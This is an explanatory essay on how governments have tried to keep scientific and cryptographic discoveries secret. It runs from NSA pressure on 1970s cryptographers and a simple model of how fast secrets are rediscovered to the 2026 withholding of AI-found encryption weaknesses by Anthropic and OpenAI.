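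No one was prosecuted. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to require licences for cryptographic research was an unconstitutional prior restraint. *Scientific American* had already described RSA in August 1977, and *Stanford Magazine* reports that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA had more power over inventors who wanted patents, because it could ask for a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. The Patent Office issued two such orders in April 1978.

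The government imposed one secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device with support from the National Science Foundation. If he had obeyed it fully, he could not have discussed his research with colleagues. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June.

The other secrecy order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio, which Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle hoped to sell cheaply. The Patent Office told them the Army was responsible. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the order had come from the NSA. After months without progress, the inventors took their story to *Science*, which printed it on 8 September. The government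 withdrew the order in October.

Neither secrecy order protected much. MIT applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977 and received it in 1983, but *Scientific American* had already published an explanation of the method. The government was suppressing a cheap telephone scrambler while anyone could read about a far more important invention. Nicolai's group and Davida escaped the orders through publicity rather than appeal. That would have been harder for an inventor whose work didn't interest newspapers.

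### Inman's case for control

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA the same month Meyer wrote his letter. He visited Stanford and Berkeley to ask why academics cared about ciphers, since he knew of almost no buyers besides governments and drug dealers. Researchers there told him that commercial computers would soon need protection and that the government was not going to provide it.

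Inman accepted that they had a point but still wanted limits. He mainly feared that foreign governments would adopt published ciphers that the NSA could not read. In a January 1979 speech, he added that open research might expose weaknesses in America's own systems. He thought the law gave him too little power to prevent either.

An internal panel offered him three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or seek voluntary cooperation. He tried Congress first. The NSA's history, as quoted by Stanford Magazine, describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that threatened academic freedom. Hellman doubted that a law would have worked anyway. He said that researchers who could not publish a paper would give a hundred talks before submitting it.

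The NSA also tried to influence what people studied. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, but the applications were a poor guide to what researchers would discover. Rivest's was so general that the NSA approved it without seeing that it might lead to something like RSA. When Adleman applied in 1979, the NSA offered to fund him itself. He refused, fearing that his work would become classified, and the foundation paid instead. The agency had more leverage through standards, because companies were reluctant to use ciphers without official approval. During the design of DES, the NSA had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

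### The voluntary review of papers

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group at the NSA's request. Hellman and Davida were both members. The group rejected a compulsory system and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one:

1. The NSA would invite authors to send it papers on cryptography before publication.
2. It would reply promptly, and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed.
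3. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five people with security clearances. The NSA would choose two, and the President's science adviser would choose three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The committee would give its opinion, but the author could still publish.

Davida dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that research was doing any harm, and that even a voluntary system would discourage people from entering the field.

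The NSA's scheme resembled Gregory Breit's 1940 system for fission papers, but without the help of journal editors or the pressure of war. It depended on authors to volunteer, while a growing industry wanted their results.

A case in 1989 showed how little the NSA could do when someone did not cooperate. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. The company sent his paper to the NSA and agreed to its request not to publish. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Biham and Shamir soon applied differential cryptanalysis to one of the ciphers.

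The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so quickly. By then far more people were working on ciphers, many of them in companies or abroad, and they had little reason to ask the NSA's opinion.

Inman also came to think he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments and companies adopted strong ciphers more slowly than he had expected, and users often made mistakes that let the agency read their messages. He said if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good ciphers available to American businesses. His original fear may still have been reasonable, since he could not have known how slow adoption would be.

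### Directive 189

Inman's dispute was part of a wider argument about whether American universities were helping the Soviet Union. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that open research accounted for very little of the technology the Soviets obtained. It recommended strict controls on a few narrow areas and openness elsewhere.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on 21 September 1985. It covers "fundamental research", which means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government must classify it. Agencies should decide whether to classify research before they award a grant, so that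 researchers know the terms in advance.

The directive rules out the kind of informal pressure that Hellman faced, at least for federally funded research, but it leaves large gaps. It doesn't cover proprietary research, so a company that keeps its results to itself gets no protection. It also allows any restriction that a statute imposes, so the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act and the export laws still apply.

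The directive seems to remain in force. The Bush administration confirmed it in November 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and the Pentagon told its staff to follow it in 2010. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, recommended reaffirming it. But it is only presidential policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress.

### Bernstein and source code

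The export rules that Meyer had cited came before the courts in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a tool for producing short fingerprints of data, into a cipher. The government restricted the export of ciphers but not of hash functions, so his program also showed that an unrestricted tool could be turned into a restricted one.

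In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper on Snuffle along with its source code, the human-readable form of the program. Officials told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. They later conceded that he could publish the paper, but not the code in electronic form. He sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, but she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce rules. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her two to one.

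The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The judges ruled on fairly narrow grounds and did not decide that all software is speech, or that the government could never restrict code. A system with clear standards, short deadlines and review by a judge might have survived.

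The decision also has no force as precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the case returned to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

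The best surviving authority is *Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2000. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. The decision binds federal courts in only four states. The court also sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, so no appeals court has issued a lasting ruling on whether the government can require a licence to publish encryption code.

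## How long a secret idea lasts

The discoveries in cryptography stayed secret for between a few months and about 16 years before outsiders published the same ideas. Some of that range is due to luck, and the rest depends on how many people are working on the problem, how hard it is, and how well those who know the answer keep it secret. A simple model shows roughly how much each factor matters.

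### A model of rediscovery and leaks

Suppose one outside group is working on a problem that someone has already solved in secret. Let *r* be the group's rate of rediscovery per year. At *r* = 0.05, the group has about a 5% chance of finding the answer each year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the group has still not found the answer after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), where exp is the exponential function. At *r* = 0.05, that chance is about 61% after ten years.

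If *n* groups work on the problem independently and at the same rate, the idea stays secret only if all of them fail. Multiplying their chances of failure gives exp(−*nrt*). With five groups, the chance that the idea is still secret after ten years falls to 8%.

The holders can also lose the idea through a leak. If leaks occur at a rate of *m* per year, the chance of avoiding one for *t* years is exp(−*mt*). The idea has to escape both dangers, so the chance that it is still secret is:

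**exp(−(*nr* + *m*)*t*)**

The half-life, the time after which this chance is 50%, is about 0.69 divided by (*nr* + *m*). The table gives some examples, using illustrative rates that do not come from data.

| Situation | *n* | *r* | *m* | Half-life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Few rivals | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 years |
| Few rivals, no leaks | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.8 years |
| Many rivals | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.2 months |
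| Many rivals, no leaks | 50 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.3 months |
| Few rivals who know a solution exists | 5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 10 months |
| Costly experiments | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.5 years |

Preventing every leak adds about nine months to a secret's half-life when there are five rivals, but only about four days when there are 50. Vetting staff and locking up documents therefore help most with ideas that few outsiders are pursuing.

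In the model, an idea is lost when the first outsider gets it, even if that outsider also keeps it secret. The model therefore measures how long the holder has the idea to itself, which can be much shorter than the time before the public learns of it.

### What changes the rates

**Knowing that a solution exists** raises *r*. A group that knows the problem is solvable is less likely to give up after a few failures and can find funding more easily. In the table, tripling *r* cuts the half-life from two years to ten months. The number of groups may rise too, as it did when the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* encouraged amateurs to work out how the hydrogen bomb works. Holders often cannot hide that a solution exists, because a weapons test or a new product shows that the idea works.

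Costly experiments reduce *n*, the number of groups, which was only two for the crucial fission experiment of early 1939. With two groups, the model gives a secret a half-life of three and a half years, and the secret is as likely to leak as to be rediscovered. Preventing leaks would double the half-life.

**An idea that depends on several earlier discoveries** is relatively safe at first if outsiders haven't made them yet. Suppose outsiders must make one other discovery before they can make the secret one, and each step has the same combined rate, *nr*. Ignoring leaks, the chance that the idea is still secret becomes exp(−*nrt*) × (1 + *nrt*). With five groups, the chance of rediscovery in the first year drops from 22% to under 3%, and the half-life rises from 2.8 years to 6.7.

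This protection disappears as soon as someone publishes the earlier idea. Quist notes that existing information sometimes supplies the "missing link" in a scientific advance. The holder therefore has a reason to hide the earlier steps as well. But keeping a whole line of research secret can also slow the holder's own country. Quist argues that it leads scientists to repeat each other's work and delays progress. In 1946 the United States released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, which reportedly increased its lead in both fields.

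### Where the assumptions fail

Groups are rarely independent. They read the same journals and hire from the same universities, so one new paper can bring all of them closer to the answer at once. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. Nobody reported it for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Such close timing would be very unlikely if the two had been searching independently at constant rates.

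Fifty laboratories that all follow the same approach may be no more likely to rediscover a secret idea than five that follow different approaches. Counting laboratories can therefore overstate the chance that a secret will be rediscovered. If the shared approach succeeds, though, several laboratories may rediscover the idea at about the same time.

Rates also change over time and differ between ideas. They can rise as a field develops, and they are close to zero at the start if the work takes at least two years. Suppose half of an agency's secrets have a combined rate of loss of 0.6 a year and the other half have a rate of 0.1. The average is 0.35, the same as in the first row of the table. After five years the agency would still have 33% of its secrets, compared with 17% if all of them had the average rate. Nearly all the survivors would come from the half with the lower rate, so a secret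 that has lasted five years is likely to outlive a new one.

### How common is multiple discovery?

The classic evidence comes from Ogburn and Thomas (1922), whose *Are Inventions Inevitable?* lists 148 cases in which several people independently made the same invention or discovery at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks from 1420 to 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, someone was bound to combine them.

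The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), proposing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes this argument, mentions Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made the same discoveries anyway, which is close to the evidence we would want on whether others will rediscover a secret idea.

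In a follow-up, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators pay attention to the problem. In the model, the first condition raises *r* and the second raises *n*. Merton also pointed out that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery itself.

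More recently, Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cited surveys of hundreds of significant technologies. In almost every case, two or more teams working independently had invented the technology at nearly the same time.

None of this gives us a rate. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of examples only show that multiple discovery is possible, because nobody has counted the discoveries that happened once. He reviews studies that tried to count both:

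- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% per project.
- Structural biologists usually deposit their protein models confidentially before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same one. This happened for 2.9% of proteins.
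- Until 2013 the American patent system held proceedings to decide which of two rival applicants had invented something first. It decided 1,329 such cases from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to about 0.02% of successful applications.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of anyone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. His percentages cover everyone working in the field, so they correspond to *nr*, not the rate of a single group. They imply a half-life of more than two decades, far longer than any in the table.

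But people hide ideas that they think are important, and important problems attract more researchers. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy suggests that if an important idea had a 10% chance of being discovered each year, it would have only a 12% chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years. The 10% figure is an illustration, but there is good evidence that important ideas tend to be discovered sooner.

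According to Clancy, the ideas least likely to be rediscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. This rarely helps anyone keep a secret, because a holder who doesn't recognise an idea's importance has no reason to hide it. It does help a holder who sees the importance before others do, as IBM and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, when few outsiders were designing ciphers.

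There are also two biases in the historical record, and they work in opposite directions:

1. **Missing secrets.** A secret that nobody has rediscovered does not appear on any list. Neither does one whose original holder never admitted to having it. The intervals known from cryptography all come from secrets that outsiders found and the holders later acknowledged. Including the rest would probably make the typical interval longer.
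2. **Missing rediscoveries.** Once a result is published, others stop looking for it. Someone who would have found it five years later reads about it instead. Published discoveries therefore seem less likely to have a second discoverer than they would have been if the first one had kept quiet.

Periods when scientists could not easily read each other's work partly avoid the second problem. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. When contacts opened up, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. During the First World War, the titles of papers from the two sides also grew less similar each year. Isolated groups can drift towards different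 questions, which makes them less likely to find the same answers.

### Software flaws

Some of the best data on how long secrets last come from computer security. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which the maker has not released a fix. Someone who finds one can report it, or keep it secret and write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into computers. Governments that keep such flaws secret want to know how soon others will find them.

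For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data from a group of researchers they call BUSBY on more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws behind these exploits were still unknown to the public, so the study includes the surviving secrets that historical lists leave out.

After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile of flaws. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. At a steady 5.7% a year, outsiders would have found 56% after 14 years. The 40% figure may be lower because outsiders found the easy flaws first and the rest were harder to find. It may also be lower because the group found many of its flaws late in the period, which left outsiders less time to find them too.

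The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A constant-rate model with the same average would put those cutoffs at 2.0 and 9.6 years, so it fits the longer lives well but underestimates how many exploits fail early. This is only a rough test, because Ablon and Bogart used constant-rate models to estimate life expectancy. Besides rediscovery, an ordinary software upgrade could also make an exploit useless, as The Intercept (2017) explains.

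The study found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret. Severe flaws and flaws in widely available programs did not become public sooner. This makes it harder to decide which secrets to keep, but the study covered so few exploits that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The data have other limits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the sample was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found a flaw and kept quiet, the study would still count it as secret. The 5.7% figure may therefore be too low for a government worried about rivals. Boeck, a blogger who criticised the study, also suspected publication bias, because groups with less favourable records could have declined to share their data.

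Herr and colleagues found a higher rate using a different method. They collected records of more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

These numbers correct the paper's first version, which, as Naked Security reported, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15–20% within a year. The authors had relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked reports as duplicates, but many of those reports came from Google's automatic testing system or from a person who had already reported the same flaw.

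The 12.7% is not an annual rate and concerns flaws that someone had reported to the software's maker, so it is hard to compare with RAND's 5.7%. The maker usually fixes a reported flaw, which leaves others less time to find it. RAND studied flaws that skilled people had kept for their own use, and those may have been harder to find.

Different groups may also be looking for different flaws. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can combine several minor flaws into a working exploit, while a less capable group has to wait for one it can use immediately. A leak of NSA hacking tools gave one small glimpse of a real government stockpile. Others had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against treating this as a 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows what the rest of the stockpile contained.

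A software flaw is much easier to find than a new scientific idea. It sits in a particular program, and a searcher can test whether a suspected flaw is real. A scientist may not know that there is anything to look for. However, a software company can make a secret flaw worthless by fixing it, which is not possible with a scientific idea.

### The spread of the hydrogen bomb

Five countries tested a hydrogen bomb within 16 years. The dates below are for two-stage weapons, the type the *Progressive* article described. The Soviet Union tested a different, more limited design in 1953.

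| Country | First test | Years after the United States | Years after its own first fission bomb |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| United States | November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Britain | November 1957 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| China | June 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

Spies helped the Soviet Union, but probably not with the crucial idea for the hydrogen bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, told Moscow about early American ideas for the bomb, but the approach he described did not work. British police arrested him in February 1950, about a year before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the successful approach, so he could not have passed it on. His information may still have helped by showing that the Americans took the project seriously.

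DeVolpi and colleagues write that Soviet scientists recognised independently that hydrogen bombs might be feasible. They argue that the secrecy around America's 1949 debate over whether to build the bomb mainly kept its own citizens from taking part. The claim about feasibility is fair, since physicists everywhere knew that fusion powers the stars. It is harder to show that Soviet scientists reached a working design without any outside clues. Fallout from American tests could have provided some, although Soviet participants denied that it did.

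The later cases were not entirely independent either. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war and knew that both superpowers had succeeded. According to some French participants, a British official told France in 1967 which of its own physicists' ideas was right. There is no firm public evidence that spying gave China its design.

The dates of the first hydrogen bomb tests are a poor measure of how long rediscovery takes, because a country has the idea before it has a working weapon. China and France did not have fission bombs until the 1960s, so they could not have tested a hydrogen bomb much sooner even with the plans. China tested one before France did, although France had tested its first fission bomb more than four years before China. Political priorities and industrial capacity probably explain more of these gaps than the difficulty of the idea.

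The United States also lost its monopoly on the idea long before the idea became public. It was the only country with the two-stage bomb for about three years, but the American public did not get a reasonably accurate account of the design until 1979. Each government that worked out the design had its own reasons not to share it. After 1955, American secrecy could no longer keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, though it may have slowed other countries.

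### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s American officials tested whether newcomers could rediscover a nuclear secret. They worried about the "Nth country", the next state to build a bomb. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from open literature alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

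The laboratory took care to prevent leaks. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, the physicists had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

The experiment was also an unusually pure case of the born-secret rule. The physicists had seen no secret designs, but they needed security clearances for whatever they produced. Most of the content of their reports is still secret, including the list of public sources they used.

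The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. Experts at Livermore concluded that the design would have worked.

If one group can usually do this in three years, its rate of rediscovery is about 0.33 a year, more than six times the illustrative rate in the model. But this is a single trial, and the conditions were favourable:

- The physicists knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known during the war.
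- They could read two decades of relevant research that had appeared since 1945.
- They were not typical. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited their report, put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.
- They could use the laboratory's computers and get other unclassified technical help.

The experiment shows that a government could not rely on the basic design staying secret. Nobody built the weapon, and the final test took place only on paper, so the experiment does not show that three physicists could have made a bomb.

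### When the idea is not enough

Keeping an idea secret delays a project only if working out the idea is the slowest part. The greatest obstacle for a would-be nuclear state is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose that takes ten years, and the country's physicists can work out a design in three while they wait. Keeping the design secret would delay the bomb only if it added more than seven years to their work.

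People who build weapons also need practical skill. In his introduction to the briefings on the experiment, Frank recalled that many people after the war believed someone could pass the secret of the atomic bomb to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

The National Security Archive connects this to a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in the *American Journal of Sociology*. They argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. A designer's judgement, for example, develops partly through criticism from senior designers. If they are right, nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented", because the skills would fade after long enough without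 use.

The first Soviet atomic bomb gives this argument some support. Fuchs had passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to test a copy. It spent much of that time obtaining uranium and building a reactor, however, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing skills. The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against the argument, since its physicists had no weapons experience and still produced a credible design. But they never had to manufacture anything, which is when many of the practical skills would have mattered.

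Tacit knowledge also affects which leaks matter most. A stolen document is less useful to someone who lacks the skills to apply it, while an experienced employee who changes sides can bring both the documents and the skills. A. Q. Khan, for example, brought Pakistan centrifuge designs and his experience of working with the machines. Tacit knowledge protects cryptographic secrets much less. Clifford Cocks's method of encryption needed no rare materials and hardly any practical skill, so once other mathematicians had the idea, they had nearly everything they needed to use it.

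## Withholding by agreement: encryption weaknesses found with AI in 2026

In 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses in encryption while testing their models. They published some of these findings and withheld others after consulting the government. The arrangement resembles the fission physicists' agreement of 1940, although this time officials took part from early on. Reports were still changing in early December, and several of the main claims come from unnamed sources.

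### The attacks published in July

On 28 July Anthropic announced two new attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither threatened any system in use.

The first was on HAWK, a digital signature method. HAWK was a candidate in a competition held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards. The competition was for "post-quantum" methods, which should resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key methods now in use, but nobody has built one.

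HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether finding one was possible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. The researcher supervising Mythos did not specialise in lattices and mostly helped with project management.

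The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

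The second attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, weakened to seven of its ten rounds. The attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than earlier methods, but it still needs an impossibly large number of encrypted messages. Mythos found it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies of the research to the government and other companies. It then published both papers in full, along with the prompts and the model's reasoning for the main idea of the AES attack. The secrecy lasted weeks and was meant to end with publication. Anthropic also asked, but did not answer, what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that mattered in practice.

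### Rumours and the lattice papers

In November rumours spread that the companies had already found such a weakness. Many of them began with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) follows what he wrote on his blog:

- **24 November.** He had heard "many, many rumours" that one or both companies could factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. He later added that a rumour was only a rumour, and that what he considered nearly certain fell far short of this.
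- **25 November.** He was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the companies were holding back one or more major results in cryptography. He expected some of the new algorithms to break encryption in use, but was much less confident about what the results were.
- **27 November.** He had specific information that a major theoretical result would appear soon and would not endanger existing systems. He had no such information about the more alarming rumours, but felt obliged to take them seriously.

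Other people left out his caveats. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard of three breakthroughs, one each in factoring, elliptic curves (the basis of many public-key systems) and Ring-LWE (a lattice problem used in post-quantum encryption).

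Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, one of which covered some versions of Ring-LWE. It described an algorithm for quantum computers that would, in theory, solve some of the problems behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards faster than any earlier method. The algorithm is faster only with keys much larger than anyone uses, and at realistic sizes it is slower than existing attacks.

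Anthropic had shown drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers, and the secret began to leak shortly before publication. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said he had received a briefing on the paper. On 29 November he posted a hash of its title, which should not reveal the title itself. But he had not mixed in any random data, so outsiders could test guesses against the hash, and somebody recovered the title by the next morning.

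More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend to assess the work. They concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and advised everyone to continue moving to them.

The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the panic on Anthropic and everyone else who had kept such a harmless result secret for weeks. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Knodel (2026) places more of the blame on the people who speculated before the papers came out. Both have a point. The delay gave cryptographers time to check the result, but it also meant that for several days nobody could publicly show that the rumours were exaggerated.

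### The findings that stayed secret

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected the security of some encryption in use. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the government's cybersecurity agency, it said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not exclude a narrower or later threat.

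An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published. The official would not name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of the Journal's article. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the government's call to upgrade encryption in a joint statement.

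Journalists then reported that, besides faster upgrades, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times account, and HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* draws on the Financial Times. Axios published a third account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

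| | New York Times | Financial Times | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | At least those two and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| Request | Pause the research, and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA | Use only tightly defined teams that coordinate with the NSA | Pause the research |
| Timing | Weeks before the report of 3 December | After a discovery separate from the lattice papers | During private talks that began in the summer |
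| Did they comply? | Unconfirmed | Not stated | Unclear whether all did |

The versions are compatible if the NSA wanted to halt general research but exempt a few people. But they differ on how much freedom the companies kept, because a company that moves its research to a small team can keep looking for weaknesses, while one that pauses cannot.

The accounts also differ on how far the companies had got. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was firmer, telling the Financial Times that there had been a "new" and "valid" discovery. He also said there was no immediate danger. Both descriptions would fit a sound mathematical result that still takes too much computing power to be practical, though nobody has confirmed that this is what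 the companies found.

### The joint statement of 5 December

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

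Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted who could see the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had also decided to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

The companies did not mention a request to pause. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), read their statement as apparently confirming that testing was continuing. That is reasonable, because the companies described their testing in the present tense and defended it. But the statement does not show that they had refused the request, since a small team working with the NSA could be doing the tests.

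As of 6 December, the companies and the government had not identified the affected systems or said how an attack would work. It was also unclear whether the two companies had found the same weakness.

### What kind of secrecy is this?

On the present evidence, the findings are being withheld voluntarily, in consultation with the government. None of the published accounts mentions a law that the government used to keep them secret, and the obvious candidates don't fit the known facts well. The findings are not nuclear, and no account suggests that the government owns or controls them, that an agency has classified them, or that either company has applied for a patent on them. The accounts don't mention export controls either. The government may, however, have used a legal power without announcing it.

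The companies may have been less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, a company that refused the NSA's request might have worried about its next release. The firms that stopped centrifuge research in the 1960s were in a similar position, because they needed the government's permits. Anthropic and OpenAI also had their own reasons to cooperate, since they rely on the same encryption as everyone else.

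If the small teams later take government contracts, or the NSA shares its own secret methods with them, officials could classify some of the results in the ordinary way. The researchers would then be bound by law as well as by their employers' agreement.

Unlike most secrets in nuclear physics, this one becomes much less useful once people have moved their systems to encryption without the weakness. In this respect it is more like a software flaw than a scientific idea.

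The method could still be harmful after every system has moved to new encryption, because the new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Old equipment will also take longer to replace than the companies' own servers. In their statement, the companies give no date for publishing the methods and do not promise to publish them at all.

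### Should the research slow down?

The case for withholding the methods is fairly strong. Defenders have to change software and equipment around the world, while an attacker might need only one working method. If the companies published now, attackers could use it before most defenders had finished. Replacements are ready, so the delay gives defenders time to switch to them.

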